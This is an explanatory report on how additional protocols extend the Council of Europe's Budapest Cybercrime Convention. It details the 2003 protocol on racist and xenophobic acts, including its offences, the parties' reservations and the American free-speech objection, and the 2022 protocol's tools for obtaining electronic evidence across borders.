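# Additional Protocols to the Budapest Cybercrime Convention as a Route to Widening a Treaty's Scope

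## What does the Budapest Convention cover, and what can a protocol add to it?

The Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, is a treaty on computer crime and electronic evidence. It opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is separate from the European Union, and its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. Governments steer the Council through its Committee of Ministers, which adopts its treaties.

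The Council has extended the Convention twice through additional protocols. An additional protocol is a separate treaty that adds to an earlier one (the parent convention) and binds only the states that also ratify the protocol. The First Protocol, of 2003, covers racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems, and the Second Protocol, of 2022, covers obtaining electronic evidence across borders. These protocols are now relevant to artificial intelligence as well, because the Council opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, and a protocol is one way to add rules on the most capable AI models to that convention.

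### Offences, powers and co-operation

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) begins by requiring every party to make certain acts crimes under its own law. Some are attacks on computers themselves: breaking into a system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging data, seriously hindering a system, and making or selling tools and passwords for any of this. Others are older crimes committed with computers, such as forgery, fraud and commercial-scale copyright infringement. The section on content-related offences covers only child sexual abuse material, not racist speech.

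The next part sets out the powers that police and prosecutors must have within their own country. They must be able to order someone to preserve data for up to ninety days, so that it isn't lost, and then order its disclosure. They must also be able to search computers and seize what they find, collect traffic data (where a message came from, where it went and when) in real time, and intercept content when investigating serious offences. A service provider must hand over subscriber information, which identifies its customer, on request. Each state sets its own safeguards for these powers, but they must protect human rights and respect proportionality.

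The last part deals with crimes and evidence that cross borders. Parties must extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them, and they must give one another mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities formally ask another's to obtain evidence for them. This procedure is slow, so a party preparing a full request can first ask the other to preserve the data for at least sixty days. Every party also keeps a contact point available 24 hours a day. A party may access data in another's territory without asking its government if the data are public or if a person with lawful authority to disclose them consents.

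The three parts differ in scope, which affects what a protocol can usefully add. The investigative powers apply to the Convention's own offences, to any other offence committed by means of a computer, and to electronic evidence of any crime. They therefore cover a kidnapping case that depends on phone messages, including a request for another state's help with it. Extradition under the Convention covers only the offences it lists. The Council of Europe's explanatory report assumes that dual criminality (the act is a crime in both states) is automatically present for those offences unless a state has made a reservation. Adding an act to the list therefore requires states that had not outlawed it to do so, and removes a common ground for refusing help.

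### How a state joins, and on what terms

By signing a treaty, a state shows that it intends to join. It agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament. Members of the Council of Europe can sign and ratify the Convention, as can four non-members that helped to draft it: Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Every other state joins by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

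The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* explains that a government that wants to accede first shows that it has a suitable law or a draft of one, and then its foreign minister, typically, writes to the Council's Secretary General. If all the existing parties agree, the Committee of Ministers sends an invitation. The convention gives every party a veto because its drafters thought each should decide with whom it enters into treaty relations. Under most other Council treaties, the Committee could, at least in theory, override a non-European party's objection to a newcomer.

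The Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) reports 82 parties, two signatories and 13 invited states as of Papua New Guinea's accession on 6 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* entry lists two later accessions, Seychelles on 17 September and Kazakhstan on 14 October. That makes 84 parties by the Council's method, which counts states from the day they accede. The Convention binds a new party from the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so it will bind Seychelles from 1 January 2027 and Kazakhstan from 1 February. In early December 2026, it is in force for 82 states. Since the Council has only 46 members, at least 38 of the 84 parties are from outside it.

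People also use treaty terms loosely, as Kazakhstan's case shows. Trend's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai ratifies Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) reported the parliamentary vote on 30 September as a ratification. In treaty terms, the vote was a domestic step, and Kazakhstan acceded two weeks later by depositing its instrument of accession in Strasbourg.

A state can adjust some obligations when it joins. A declaration chooses among options in the text. Article 2 makes it a crime to access a computer without right, and a state may declare that it will punish this only where the intruder got past a security measure. A reservation goes further by excluding or changing an obligation for that state. New Zealand, which acceded in August 2025, reserved the right not to make surveillance warrants available for intercepting traffic data in cases involving offences that carry less than seven years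 in prison. It also declined to expand the jurisdiction its law already gave it over crimes that its citizens commit wholly abroad.

The Convention permits only the reservations it lists, and a state must make any reservation when it signs or when it deposits its instrument. The drafters said they wanted as many states as possible to join without giving up their own legal concepts, but kept the list short so that the treaty would mean roughly the same thing everywhere. States are supposed to withdraw their reservations as soon as circumstances permit, but there is no deadline, and the Secretary General only occasionally enquires about them.

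### Three senses of "widening scope"

Someone who proposes to widen the scope of a treaty like this may have any of three things in mind.

- **More conduct.** The treaty comes to cover acts that it did not cover before. The First Protocol does this.
- **More tools.** The acts stay the same, but authorities gain new ways to investigate them or to help one another. The Second Protocol does this.
- **More states.** The text stays as it is and further countries take on its duties, as Seychelles and Kazakhstan have just done.

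A protocol may add conduct or tools to the Convention, but it brings no new state into it, and its own membership starts at zero. It can therefore succeed in extending the text but fail to bind as many states as the Convention does. Measured by how many states owe each duty, the result may be one large treaty with two smaller ones attached.

The Council of Europe reported in a review of its training programmes that 134 states had brought their criminal law on computer offences into line with the Convention by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Many of those states are not parties, so they have no treaty obligation to keep these laws and cannot use the Convention's channels to request evidence.

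### Four ways to extend the Convention

Two bodies share the work of changing the treaty. In the Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY), each party to the treaty has one vote, whether or not it belongs to the Council of Europe. The drafters wanted non-members to take part on an equal footing. The Committee of Ministers represents only the Council's 46 members, so Japan and the United States can shape a text in the T-CY but have no seat in the body that adopts it.

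| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | What one objector can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | Every party | The entire change |
| Guidance note | Every party voting in the T-CY | Nobody anew; it records a shared reading of existing duties | The note, but not an ordinary T-CY opinion |
| New treaty | The states that negotiate it, by whatever rule they set | States that ratify it | Its own participation, if the others can outvote it |
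| Additional protocol | The T-CY, by two-thirds if consensus fails, and the Committee of Ministers; then each state for itself | Parties that ratify it | Its own participation, once the text exists |

Any party may propose an amendment. The European Committee on Crime Problems, a Council of Europe committee on criminal law, gives an opinion, and the Committee of Ministers consults the non-member parties and may then adopt the text. The amendment comes into force thirty days after all 84 parties have accepted it, so a single government can block it just by not replying. Each new accession adds another required acceptance. The drafters accepted the unanimity requirement because they wanted the Convention to evolve uniformly. They intended the procedure for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character" and pointed to additional protocols for major ones.

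A guidance note does not change the Convention's text. The T-CY decided in December 2012 to issue such notes and adopted the first ones in June 2013, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime Convention Committee*, a profile on an internet-policy site. The Council of Europe's official booklet now reprints notes on botnets, denial-of-service attacks, phishing, spam and new forms of malware, and its *Milestones* also lists one on ransomware from November 2022. Notes can address new kinds of attack because the Convention describes offences by their effect. For example, Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system by transmitting data, which includes denial-of-service attacks even though the 2001 text does not use that term.

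Under the Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026), a guidance note needs unanimity. Without it, two-thirds of the votes cast are still enough for an ordinary opinion, which carries less weight because it no longer expresses the common understanding of all the parties. The convention's text sets a harder limit. Interpretation can bring a new technique under an old offence, but no reading of the 2001 list of offences could have produced a ban on racist propaganda. A guidance note can therefore widen scope only in the first of the three senses, and only in marginal cases.

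Negotiators who start a new treaty are not bound by the old text or the old membership. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) recounts how the United Nations General Assembly took this route, adopting its own cybercrime convention on 24 December 2024. The negotiators could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single state could block the text. According to a Digital Watch summary of the talks, Iran forced votes on passages in four articles, but the proposals to delete them failed and the committee approved the draft.

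A new treaty starts with no parties and has to gain them after it is adopted. By 4 December 2026, ninety-six countries had signed the UN convention, but only three had ratified it of the forty needed, and the United States had not signed, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The treaty is still new and may still overtake the Budapest Convention. Its members will meet in January 2027, before it is in force, to consider negotiating a protocol to it.

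An additional protocol falls between these routes. It keeps the parent convention's definitions, committee and pool of parties. Its supporters can proceed without waiting for every government to agree, but they give up the uniformity that the unanimity rule for amendments was meant to protect.

### From a proposal to a protocol in force

The Convention has no article on how to make a protocol. It only requires the parties to consult periodically on, among other things, "possible supplementation or amendment" of the text, and the T-CY has based its practice for making protocols on those words.

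The idea for the Second Additional Protocol came from a T-CY working group on evidence held in the cloud. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2022) to the protocol records that the full committee approved terms of reference on 8 June 2017 and decided to start drafting on its own initiative. Drafting took about four years. By the Council's count, more than 600 experts from 75 countries and international organisations contributed, over almost 100 negotiating sessions. The Council says the work took this effort because the tools and safeguards had to work in the legal systems of all the parties, and the wording had to be precise enough for criminal law but loose enough to stay usable as technology changed.

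The T-CY then approved the draft and sent it to the Committee of Ministers, which adopted it on 17 November 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *25th Plenary Meeting of the T-CY* (2021). If the T-CY cannot reach consensus on a draft, its current rules allow approval by two-thirds of the votes cast, so a single party cannot block it at that stage. The Convention sets no voting rule for adoption by the Committee of Ministers, which follows the Council's statute.

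Adopting a protocol fixes its wording but creates no duties. States could not sign or ratify the Second Protocol until it opened for signature in Strasbourg on 12 May 2022, nearly five years after the T-CY had commissioned it. A protocol enters into force once it has the number of ratifications set in its final clauses. The Convention required five, including at least three from Council members, which the drafters considered slightly demanding because Council treaties usually required three. Such a low threshold lets a few willing states start without the rest, but it also means that one can infer very little from a protocol's being in force about how many states it binds.

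### Why a protocol binds only the states that ratify it

A state takes on treaty obligations by consenting to them, and its consent to one treaty does not extend to a later one written by other governments. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. If some parties agree to amend a treaty, the amending agreement does not bind parties that do not join it. A vote in the Committee of Ministers cannot replace consent, especially for the 38 or more parties that have no seat there.

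Parties to the Convention can therefore have different obligations to one another, depending on which protocols they have ratified. Suppose that states A and B have ratified the Second Protocol and state C has ratified only the Convention. Prosecutors in A can use the protocol's faster procedures with B. When they need evidence from C, they must rely on the Convention and ordinary mutual legal assistance, and C breaches no obligation by insisting on this. Article 39 of the Convention allows parties to regulate their relations differently among themselves, provided that they do so consistently with its objectives and principles. A and B may therefore go further than C, but they cannot use a protocol to undo what all three have agreed.

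Kazakhstan and Seychelles are in C's position by default, since accession to the Convention commits a state to neither protocol. But a party to the Convention can join the protocols without a further request, as the Council of Europe explains in a leaflet on the Convention. The vetoes that can block accession to the Convention therefore do not apply to joining the protocols.

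## Why did racist and xenophobic acts need a separate protocol, and what does it require?

The drafters of the Budapest Convention considered including racist propaganda among its offences, alongside child sexual abuse material, but could not agree. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) records that the idea had "significant support", but that some delegations were strongly concerned about freedom of expression. The drafting committee therefore referred the idea of a separate protocol to the European Committee on Crime Problems.

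A minority could keep the offence out because the negotiators generally adopted provisions by consensus. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, a set of questions and answers from around the end of 2003, this practice gave the United States "a real voice" in the drafting even though it was not a Council member. The explanatory report does not name the delegations that objected, but the United States openly made the same free-speech objection once work on the protocol began.

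### From a missing article to a separate treaty

The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, an advisory body of members of national parliaments, debated the draft Convention in 2001. One amendment would have added an Article 9 bis banning the spread of racial hatred online. The Assembly's legal committee preferred a protocol, according to a record of the debate on the website of Cyber-Rights, a civil-liberties group. The Assembly then called for one immediately, to extend the Convention to new kinds of offence, including the spread of racist propaganda. The Committee of Ministers gave the drafting to an expert group, PC-RX, which had to define the new offences and decide how far the Convention's powers should apply to them.

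Much of the argument was about the companies that host websites. In *Racism and xenophobia in cyberspace*, a report to the Assembly, Tallo (2001) asked for the protocol to cover "unlawful hosting" as well as hate messages. The law firm WilmerHale explained in a note to clients, *Europe Attempts to Criminalize Unpopular Speech on the Internet*, that the term referred to hate messages on servers in the United States. Supporters said they were targeting Europeans who used American hosts to evade European law. Under one proposal, other states could have asked the United States to order a host to remove such material.

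A French court had already ordered Yahoo!, an American internet company, to stop French users from seeing Nazi items on its auction site or pay $13,000 a day. In 2001 a federal judge in California ruled that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, did not allow France to regulate an American resident's speech in this way. An appeals court threw out the case in 2006 without settling the free-speech question.

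American opposition to the protocol came from inside and outside government. Two assistant attorneys general wrote to the chair of PC-RX on 13 December 2001, as *Hate-Speech Protocol to Cybercrime Convention* (2002) records, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others wrote to the US Secretary of State and Attorney General in February 2002. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, joined a coalition letter that objected to banning racist speech and to making internet providers liable for what their customers wrote.

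PC-RX left out unlawful hosting. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe protested in *Draft additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2002), arguing that a single non-member state should not override Europe's common values, even if that state threatened not to join. It did not name the state, presumably the United States. The Assembly proposed six amendments, including an offence of unlawful hosting and the deletion of a reservation it called "abusive". The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 7 November 2002 without any of the six.

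Leaving out hosting did not persuade the United States to join. The U.S. Department of Justice explained that the country had taken part in the negotiations despite doubting that the protocol would be compatible with its constitution, and that it had told the Council it would not become a party.

### What counts as racist and xenophobic material

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the First Protocol, defines racist and xenophobic material as any text, image or other representation of ideas or theories that "advocates, promotes or incites hatred, discrimination or violence" against a person or group based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Religion counts only "if used as a pretext for any of these factors", so the definition covers an attack on Muslims that is really aimed at Arabs, but not one aimed only at Muslim beliefs.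 The definition does not include sex, sexual orientation or disability.

The drafters wrote that the definition concerns the conduct to which material may lead, not the feelings or beliefs it expresses. It therefore covers a post that urges readers to hate a group, but should not cover one that merely expresses dislike of the group. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because the drafters defined hatred as "intense dislike or enmity", and a forceful expression of dislike may also encourage others to feel it.

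All the offences require a person to act intentionally and "without right". The second condition can exempt people such as academics who study propaganda and police officers who collect it as evidence. Each state defines "intentionally" for itself, which later proved important for internet companies.

### The offences

**Dissemination** (Article 3) means distributing racist and xenophobic material to the public, or making it publicly available, through a computer system. Compiling links to help others find the material can count. Private messages do not count, but a forum that requires a password is still public if anyone who asks can get one. Whether a message to several people is private depends partly on how many there are and their relationship to the sender.

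Article 4 covers **threats** to commit a serious crime against people because of their race or another listed characteristic. Each state decides which crimes are serious. Unlike the ban on dissemination, this article covers private messages. The drafters knew that most countries already punished threats in general, but wanted to leave no doubt that racist threats must be punished too.

**Insults** (Article 5) must be public, and the expression itself must make clear that the insult is connected with the victim's membership of the group. The drafters described an insult as an offensive, contemptuous or invective expression that harms a person's honour or dignity. It need not encourage anyone to act.

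Article 6 of the protocol covers public material that denies, grossly minimises, approves or justifies genocide or crimes against humanity. The Assembly welcomed the protocol as the first international instrument to penalise such material. The article applies only to crimes established by a final decision of the Nuremberg tribunal or of another international court whose jurisdiction the party recognises. It therefore covers the Holocaust and, for states that recognise the court on the former Yugoslavia, the genocide at Srebrenica. No such court has ruled on the mass killing of Armenians in 1915, so the article does not cover it.

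Article 7 makes it a crime to intentionally aid or abet any of these offences. The protocol does not punish attempts, because the drafters considered many of the offences to be preparatory already.

### What a party may leave out

A party can narrow three of the offences, and 14 of the protocol's 38 parties have narrowed at least one. The entry *Aanvullend Protocol bij het Verdrag inzake de bestrijding van strafbare feiten* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, contains the text of every party's statements.

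| Offence | What a party may leave out | What it must still punish | Parties that have narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | Material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence | Material that promotes hatred or violence, or discrimination linked to either | 6 |
| Threats | Nothing | Every racist threat of a serious crime | None |
| Insults | Either the whole offence, or only insults that do not expose the victim to hatred, contempt or ridicule | Nothing after a full reservation; otherwise, insults that have this effect | 6 |
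| Denial and justification | Either the whole offence, or only denial and gross minimisation without intent to incite hatred, discrimination or violence | Nothing after a full reservation; otherwise, approval, justification, and denial with that intent | 12 |
| Aiding and abetting | Nothing separately | Intentional help with the offences that the party has kept | None |

The reservation on dissemination works in two steps. A state may first choose not to criminalize the spread of material that promotes discrimination but not hatred or violence, as long as it offers another effective remedy, such as a civil claim. If its established free-speech principles rule out even that remedy, it need not act against the material. The Assembly wanted to delete this second step. Neither step allows a state to tolerate public material that promotes racial hatred or violence.

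The partial option on denial lets a state require intent only for denial and gross minimisation. A state that uses this option must still punish anyone who approves of or justifies the Holocaust, whatever their intent. Montenegro wanted to require intent for all four kinds of statement, so it relied on the general power to reserve the article in part. France left the offence intact but specified that it would count only international criminal courts that its authorities had explicitly recognised.

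States have not always followed the protocol's rules on reservations. Denmark cited the limited reservation on dissemination but claimed a right to refrain "fully or to partially" from criminalising the acts the article covers. Iceland ratified in January 2023 but did not submit its reservations until the end of March, when it apologised for "human error". The protocol requires a state to make reservations when it signs or deposits its instrument. The Dutch database records no objection from any party to either state's reservations.

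### How the Convention's powers apply

Article 8 applies the Convention's rules on company liability, penalties and jurisdiction to the new offences. It also extends the Convention's investigative powers and its provisions on international co-operation to them.

The Convention's powers already cover any offence committed by means of a computer, so a state that bans racist propaganda could use them domestically without the protocol.

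The protocol's larger benefit is in cases that cross borders. If two states have both made an act a crime, neither can refuse the other's request for lack of dual criminality. The Convention also allows extradition if both states punish the act with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. The drafters described this easier co-operation as one of the protocol's two purposes, along with bringing national criminal laws closer together. Each reservation reduces the benefit, because a state that doesn't punish an act may be unable to help a state that does.

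### One post in three states

Suppose someone publicly posts that the Nazi gas chambers never existed, without insulting anyone or urging hatred. Germany has accepted Article 6 in full, while Norway applies it only to "hatred offences". The United States is a party to the Convention but not to the protocol.

| State | Must it make the post a crime? | Must it help another state to prosecute? |
|---|---|---|
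| Germany | Yes | Yes, if the post is also a crime in the state that asks |
| Norway | No | Not if its law requires dual criminality for the help requested |
| United States | No | No, if helping would violate the First Amendment |

Germany's duties matter most in its dealings with other states that have accepted the article in full, such as Portugal. Norway and the United States have little reason to ask Germany for help with this post, because it is not a crime in either country.

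A German request to Norway is harder. Norway's reservation removes its duty to punish the post but does not forbid it to help. The obstacle is the law on mutual legal assistance. Hansen (2023), an adviser at Norway's national criminal investigation service, pointed out in *Presentation notes from Eirik Trønnes Hansen, senior adviser, NCIS Norway* that this law often requires dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. Hansen advised looking at all the facts of a case, because other statements by the same person might break Norwegian law.

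He gave the example of a high-school teacher whose conviction Norway's Supreme Court upheld in 1977. The teacher had told a newspaper that a historian's doubts about the gas chambers seemed "very credible", but prosecutors did not seek a conviction for that remark. The conviction rested on other statements, including one that Jews in Norway should emigrate or live in isolation. If the imaginary post contained a similar demand, Norway could treat it as hate speech and would have a basis for helping Germany.

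The same addition would probably make no difference in the United States. The Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, so Germany can still ask the United States to identify the author, and the United States needs a ground for refusing. The U.S. Department of Justice cited the First Amendment as one. The department also stated that a country outside the protocol would not have to help others investigate the acts the protocol prohibits, which is right in effect but simplifies the law. A request only to preserve the data is harder to refuse, because under the Convention a state can require dual criminality at that stage only if it has reserved the right to do so.

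### The free-speech objection

At a conference in Paris, R. Alexander Acosta, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, explained the American position. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* that a state may punish advocacy only when it incites imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it (Acosta, 2004, in *OSCE Meeting on the Relationship between Racist, Xenophobic and Anti-Semitic Propaganda*). The protocol requires neither imminence nor likelihood. An essay arguing that an ethnic minority should one day be driven out by force would be criminal under Article 3, but American law would normally protect it.

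Reservations could not solve the American problem. The United States could have opted out of the articles on insults and denial altogether, but every party must punish the public promotion of racial hatred or violence. Threats were less of an obstacle. Acosta described the prosecution of a student who had emailed death threats to 60 Asian students, and said his division was pursuing similar cases.

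He also argued that bans do harm because they push racist ideas underground, where opponents cannot rebut them, and make the people who express them more appealing by letting them seem persecuted. He added that minorities have the most to lose from limits on speech, since the American civil rights movement depended on the freedom to criticise and organise.

The protocol's drafters started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs but allows limits to protect the rights of others. They relied on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, including a 1998 judgment that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust falls outside this protection. They also stated in the preamble that the protocol was not meant to affect established free-speech principles in national law, and allowed the reservations described above.

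The two sides disagree about what justifies a criminal ban. Acosta would require a threat, direct help with a crime, or incitement to imminent lawbreaking. The drafters thought the content of a message could be enough, because racist material can violate the rights of the people it targets even if no crime follows. More evidence on whether bans reduce racism would not fully settle the disagreement, and neither side offered much. Acosta relied on history and on how he expected people to react, and the drafters relied mainly on law.

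The objection has also been raised outside the United States. In 2007, a Norwegian expert committee on cybercrime considered whether to ban genocide denial. It concluded that a ban would write one version of history into law and move the debate into "hidden circles", and that it could turn offenders into martyrs. These arguments are close to Acosta's, but Norway was able to join the protocol because it could enter a reservation on the offence that troubled its committee most. The committee cited the preamble in support of such a reservation.

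### Companies that carry or host content

Critics of the early proposals feared that an internet company could be held criminally liable for a customer's post. The drafters answered in the explanatory report that a provider is not liable merely for carrying racist or xenophobic material or hosting a site that contains it, and that it has no duty to monitor what customers publish. A provider commits an offence only if it has the intent that national law requires.

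That protects a company that knows nothing about a post. The company's liability is less clear if someone reports the post and the company leaves it up. The protocol has no procedure for reporting or removing material, and because each state defines intent for itself, one state might treat the company's inaction as intentional while another does not. The drafters therefore left much of the dispute about hosting to national law.

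### How parties apply the protocol

According to the Council of Europe's *Countering online xenophobia and racism* (2023), the Council commissioned a study for the protocol's twentieth anniversary to help states apply the protocol and encourage more to join. Alexander Brown of the University of East Anglia wrote the study with the Octopus Project, a Council programme on cybercrime.

Brown's *Implementing the Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime on Xenophobia and Racism* draws on a questionnaire about good practices completed by France, Germany, Norway, Slovakia and Spain, and on other material provided by Brazil and Serbia. It also uses country reports by the Council's anti-racism commission, searches of European Court of Human Rights cases, and academic work on hate speech.

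Most of its examples of good practice concerned institutions rather than new offences. They included online platforms and telephone hotlines for reporting hate speech, specialised police units and prosecutors, better statistics, training, and co-operation between agencies. Brown also listed courts that had interpreted existing laws consistently with the protocol. The more ambitious ideas included special rules for social media platforms, criminal liability for their senior managers, and constitutional amendments recognising limits on hate speech.

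The Council of Europe's *Implementing the First Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2023) found that the protocol's benefits include a more consistent legal framework, greater clarity for service providers, and help in meeting the dual criminality requirement. These benefits fit the protocol's text, but the study is weak evidence of how well the protocol works in most countries. Only five of the protocol's 35 parties at the time answered the questionnaire, and they were asked for good practices, not typical ones or failures.

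Norway, a party to the protocol, has no special offence for racist speech online. Hansen (2023), in *Guidance to the implementation of the protocol on Xenophobia and Racism*, explains that Norway's general hate speech law punishes public statements that threaten or insult people, or promote hatred, persecution or contempt of them, with up to three years in prison. The law protects more groups than the protocol requires, including religious believers, disabled people and sexual minorities. Cases usually begin with complaints from individuals. In his presentation notes, Hansen wrote that there were few cases compared with the number of possibly racist statements in society, and he listed public debate, platforms' own rules and the national equality ombud as other ways of dealing with such statements.

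## What does the 2022 protocol let investigators do?

Investigators often need data held by a company in another country, even for local crimes. The offender, the victim and the police may live in the same town while the offender's email provider is on another continent. Police powers stop at the border, so the main way to get such data for use in court is mutual legal assistance. The Second Protocol adds faster ways to get some of this data, but investigators cannot use them yet because the protocol is not in force. The Council of Europe's web page on the treaty, *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, still listed only four ratifications in early October 2026.

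### How slow is mutual legal assistance?

The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY) assessed in 2013 and 2014 how well mutual legal assistance worked for computer data. Its *T-CY assessment report* (2014) drew on replies and comments from 42 states. It concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm", and that authorities abandoned many requests and the related investigations.

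This range comes from officials' experience, not from measured response times. Most states had no statistics on requests for computer data, and only ten, including Australia, Belgium and Norway, reported delays of six to 24 months. Many investigators seem to have avoided the procedure, judging by the few figures states supplied. Romania sent 284 requests in 2012 and Turkey 364, but Japan sent one in 2013. Informal exchanges between police forces were roughly 10 to 50 times as common as formal requests. They were quicker, but courts often could not accept the results as evidence.

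States gave several reasons for the delays. Translation was slow, expensive and often poor. Many requests were incomplete, too broad, or did not meet the other state's legal threshold. Armenia and Belgium said foreign states would not help without a formal request, but they could not write an adequate request without the information they were asking for. Cyprus and the United States said they had too many requests to handle.

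States most often requested subscriber information, which is usually less sensitive than the content of messages. The Cybercrime Convention Committee concluded that the volume of these requests slowed the whole system, so a quicker route for them would speed up other requests too. Some investigators already used a quicker route, writing directly to foreign providers, especially American ones, which sometimes answered voluntarily. But the conditions for this were unclear, and prosecutors in some countries still had to follow up with a formal request before they could use the answer in court.

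Cloud computing made it harder even to know which state to ask. According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *Criminal justice access to electronic evidence in the cloud* (2016), a provider may be headquartered in one country, follow the law of a second and store the data in a third. It may also copy or move data between countries, and may not easily know where the data are at a given moment.

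### Drafting the protocol, 2017 to 2021

The 2014 assessment ended with six ideas that might need a new protocol. The T-CY's cloud-evidence group developed the proposals further before drafting began in 2017. Four of the six ideas became tools in the Second Protocol: quick disclosure of who is behind an account, orders that one state sends to another, rules for contacting foreign providers directly, and joint investigation teams.

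The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) describes the work that followed. The T-CY planned to finish by December 2019 but extended the deadline to December 2020 and then to May 2021. Representatives of the parties met in ten drafting plenaries, and a group of their experts met 16 times to prepare text. Under a mandate from June 2019, the European Commission negotiated for the parties that belonged to the European Union. The drafters published articles as they provisionally agreed on them, and held six rounds of consultation with civil society, companies and data-protection experts. Because of the pandemic, they held more than 65 meetings online from March 2020.

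The T-CY approved the draft on 28 May 2021. Jafarov (2021) reported on it for the Parliamentary Assembly's legal committee in September, in *Draft Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol in November.

Several parties where English is not an official language wanted the protocol to require every state to accept requests in English, because the large providers use it and translators for some pairs of languages are hard to find. The drafters decided against this because some states have official-language laws that rule it out, and others share a language and don't need English. Each state instead chooses which languages it will accept, and the T-CY will ask states about their choices once a year.

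The drafters also dropped two proposals that many parties wanted. One covered undercover investigations online. The other, "extension of searches", concerned police who are searching one computer and want to continue into a connected one. Both needed more time and consultation, and the drafters suggested dealing with them elsewhere, possibly in a separate treaty. Without them, the protocol gives police no power to enter a computer system abroad on their own, and all its tools depend on a company or another government to provide the evidence.

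### The seven tools

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2021) reproduces the protocol's text, which sets the following terms.

| Tool | Who asks whom | What they can get | Time limit | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name requests (Article 6) | An investigating authority asks a registrar or registry abroad | The identity and contact details of whoever registered a domain name | Set in the request | The authority may ask for reasons and consult the other state |
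| Direct orders (Article 7) | An investigating authority orders a service provider abroad | Subscriber information | 30 days, or longer if the order says so | The authority may use Article 8 or other mutual legal assistance |
| Orders the other state enforces (Article 8) | One state asks another to enforce its order | Subscriber information and traffic data | 45 days to serve the provider, then 20 days for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data | The other state must notify the asking state, which may try ordinary mutual legal assistance |
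| Emergency disclosure (Article 9) | One state's 24-hour contact point asks another's | Any stored data that a provider holds, including content | No number of days; a "rapidly expedited" decision | The other state must quickly report its decision and any conditions or alternatives |
| Emergency mutual assistance (Article 10) | One state asks another, normally through central authorities | Any form of mutual legal assistance | No number of days; a "rapidly expedited" response | The usual rules on refusing mutual legal assistance apply |
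| Video hearings (Article 11) | One state asks another | Testimony or a statement from a witness or expert | None | The other state must give its reasons |
| Joint investigation teams (Article 12) | Authorities in two or more states agree to work together | Evidence that the team's members gather | Set by agreement | There is no team, since no state has to join one |

Police can use these tools only in specific criminal investigations or proceedings, not to collect data in bulk. The protocol also has its own safeguards for personal data.

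### Going directly to companies

Article 6 helps investigators find out who registered a website's domain name, a common early step in a phishing or online fraud case. Registrars sell these names to the public, and registries keep the official database for each ending, such as .com or .fr. Anyone could once look up a registrant's name, address, email and phone number, but some of these details are no longer public.

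Under Article 6, investigators can ask a foreign registrar or registry for information that identifies a domain name's registrant or gives their contact details, without going through the company's government. Answering is voluntary, even if the investigators' own law calls the request an order. The company's state must allow it to answer but doesn't have to compel it. The request must identify the domain and the details investigators want, but it doesn't have to describe the case, because police usually want to keep the facts of an investigation from private companies. The Council of Europe encourages companies to explain any refusal, since the reason may help investigators decide what to try next.

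Under Article 7, an authority can order an email company, social media company or other service provider in another party's territory to disclose specific subscriber information it has stored, such as the customer's name, address, phone number and payment details. This may include the internet protocol (IP) address, the number that identifies the internet connection the customer used to create the account.

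The provider must be physically present in the other state, so a contract with a local company is not enough. The data can be stored anywhere, as long as the provider possesses or controls it. This avoids much of the difficulty with cloud storage, because investigators need to find the company but not its servers.

The Convention already lets a state order subscriber information from providers that are located or offer services in its territory. Article 7 of the protocol extends this power to providers in another party's territory, even if they don't offer services in the investigators' state.

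An order under Article 7 has less force than its name suggests, because the state that issues it cannot enforce it alone. The provider's state must make it lawful for the provider to comply, and may also make compliance compulsory. If the provider refuses, or doesn't disclose the information in time, investigators have to go through that state's government.

That government may also be involved from the start. It can require a copy of every order and a summary of the facts, or require providers to consult it in certain circumstances. It can then stop the disclosure if disclosure might harm its own investigations, or if it could have refused a mutual legal assistance request for the same information. States may also opt out of Article 7 entirely, but then they cannot use it themselves.

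### Having another state enforce an order

Under Article 8, the investigators' state sends its order to the provider's state, which must make the order enforceable. The provider's state may treat the order as equivalent to one of its own, endorse it, or issue a new one. The procedure covers subscriber information and traffic data, but a state can opt out of providing traffic data.

The asking state sends supporting information with the order, including the facts of the case, the offence and its penalties, why the data are relevant, and why the authorities believe the provider has them. The other state needs this information to decide whether to help, but must not show it to the provider without permission.

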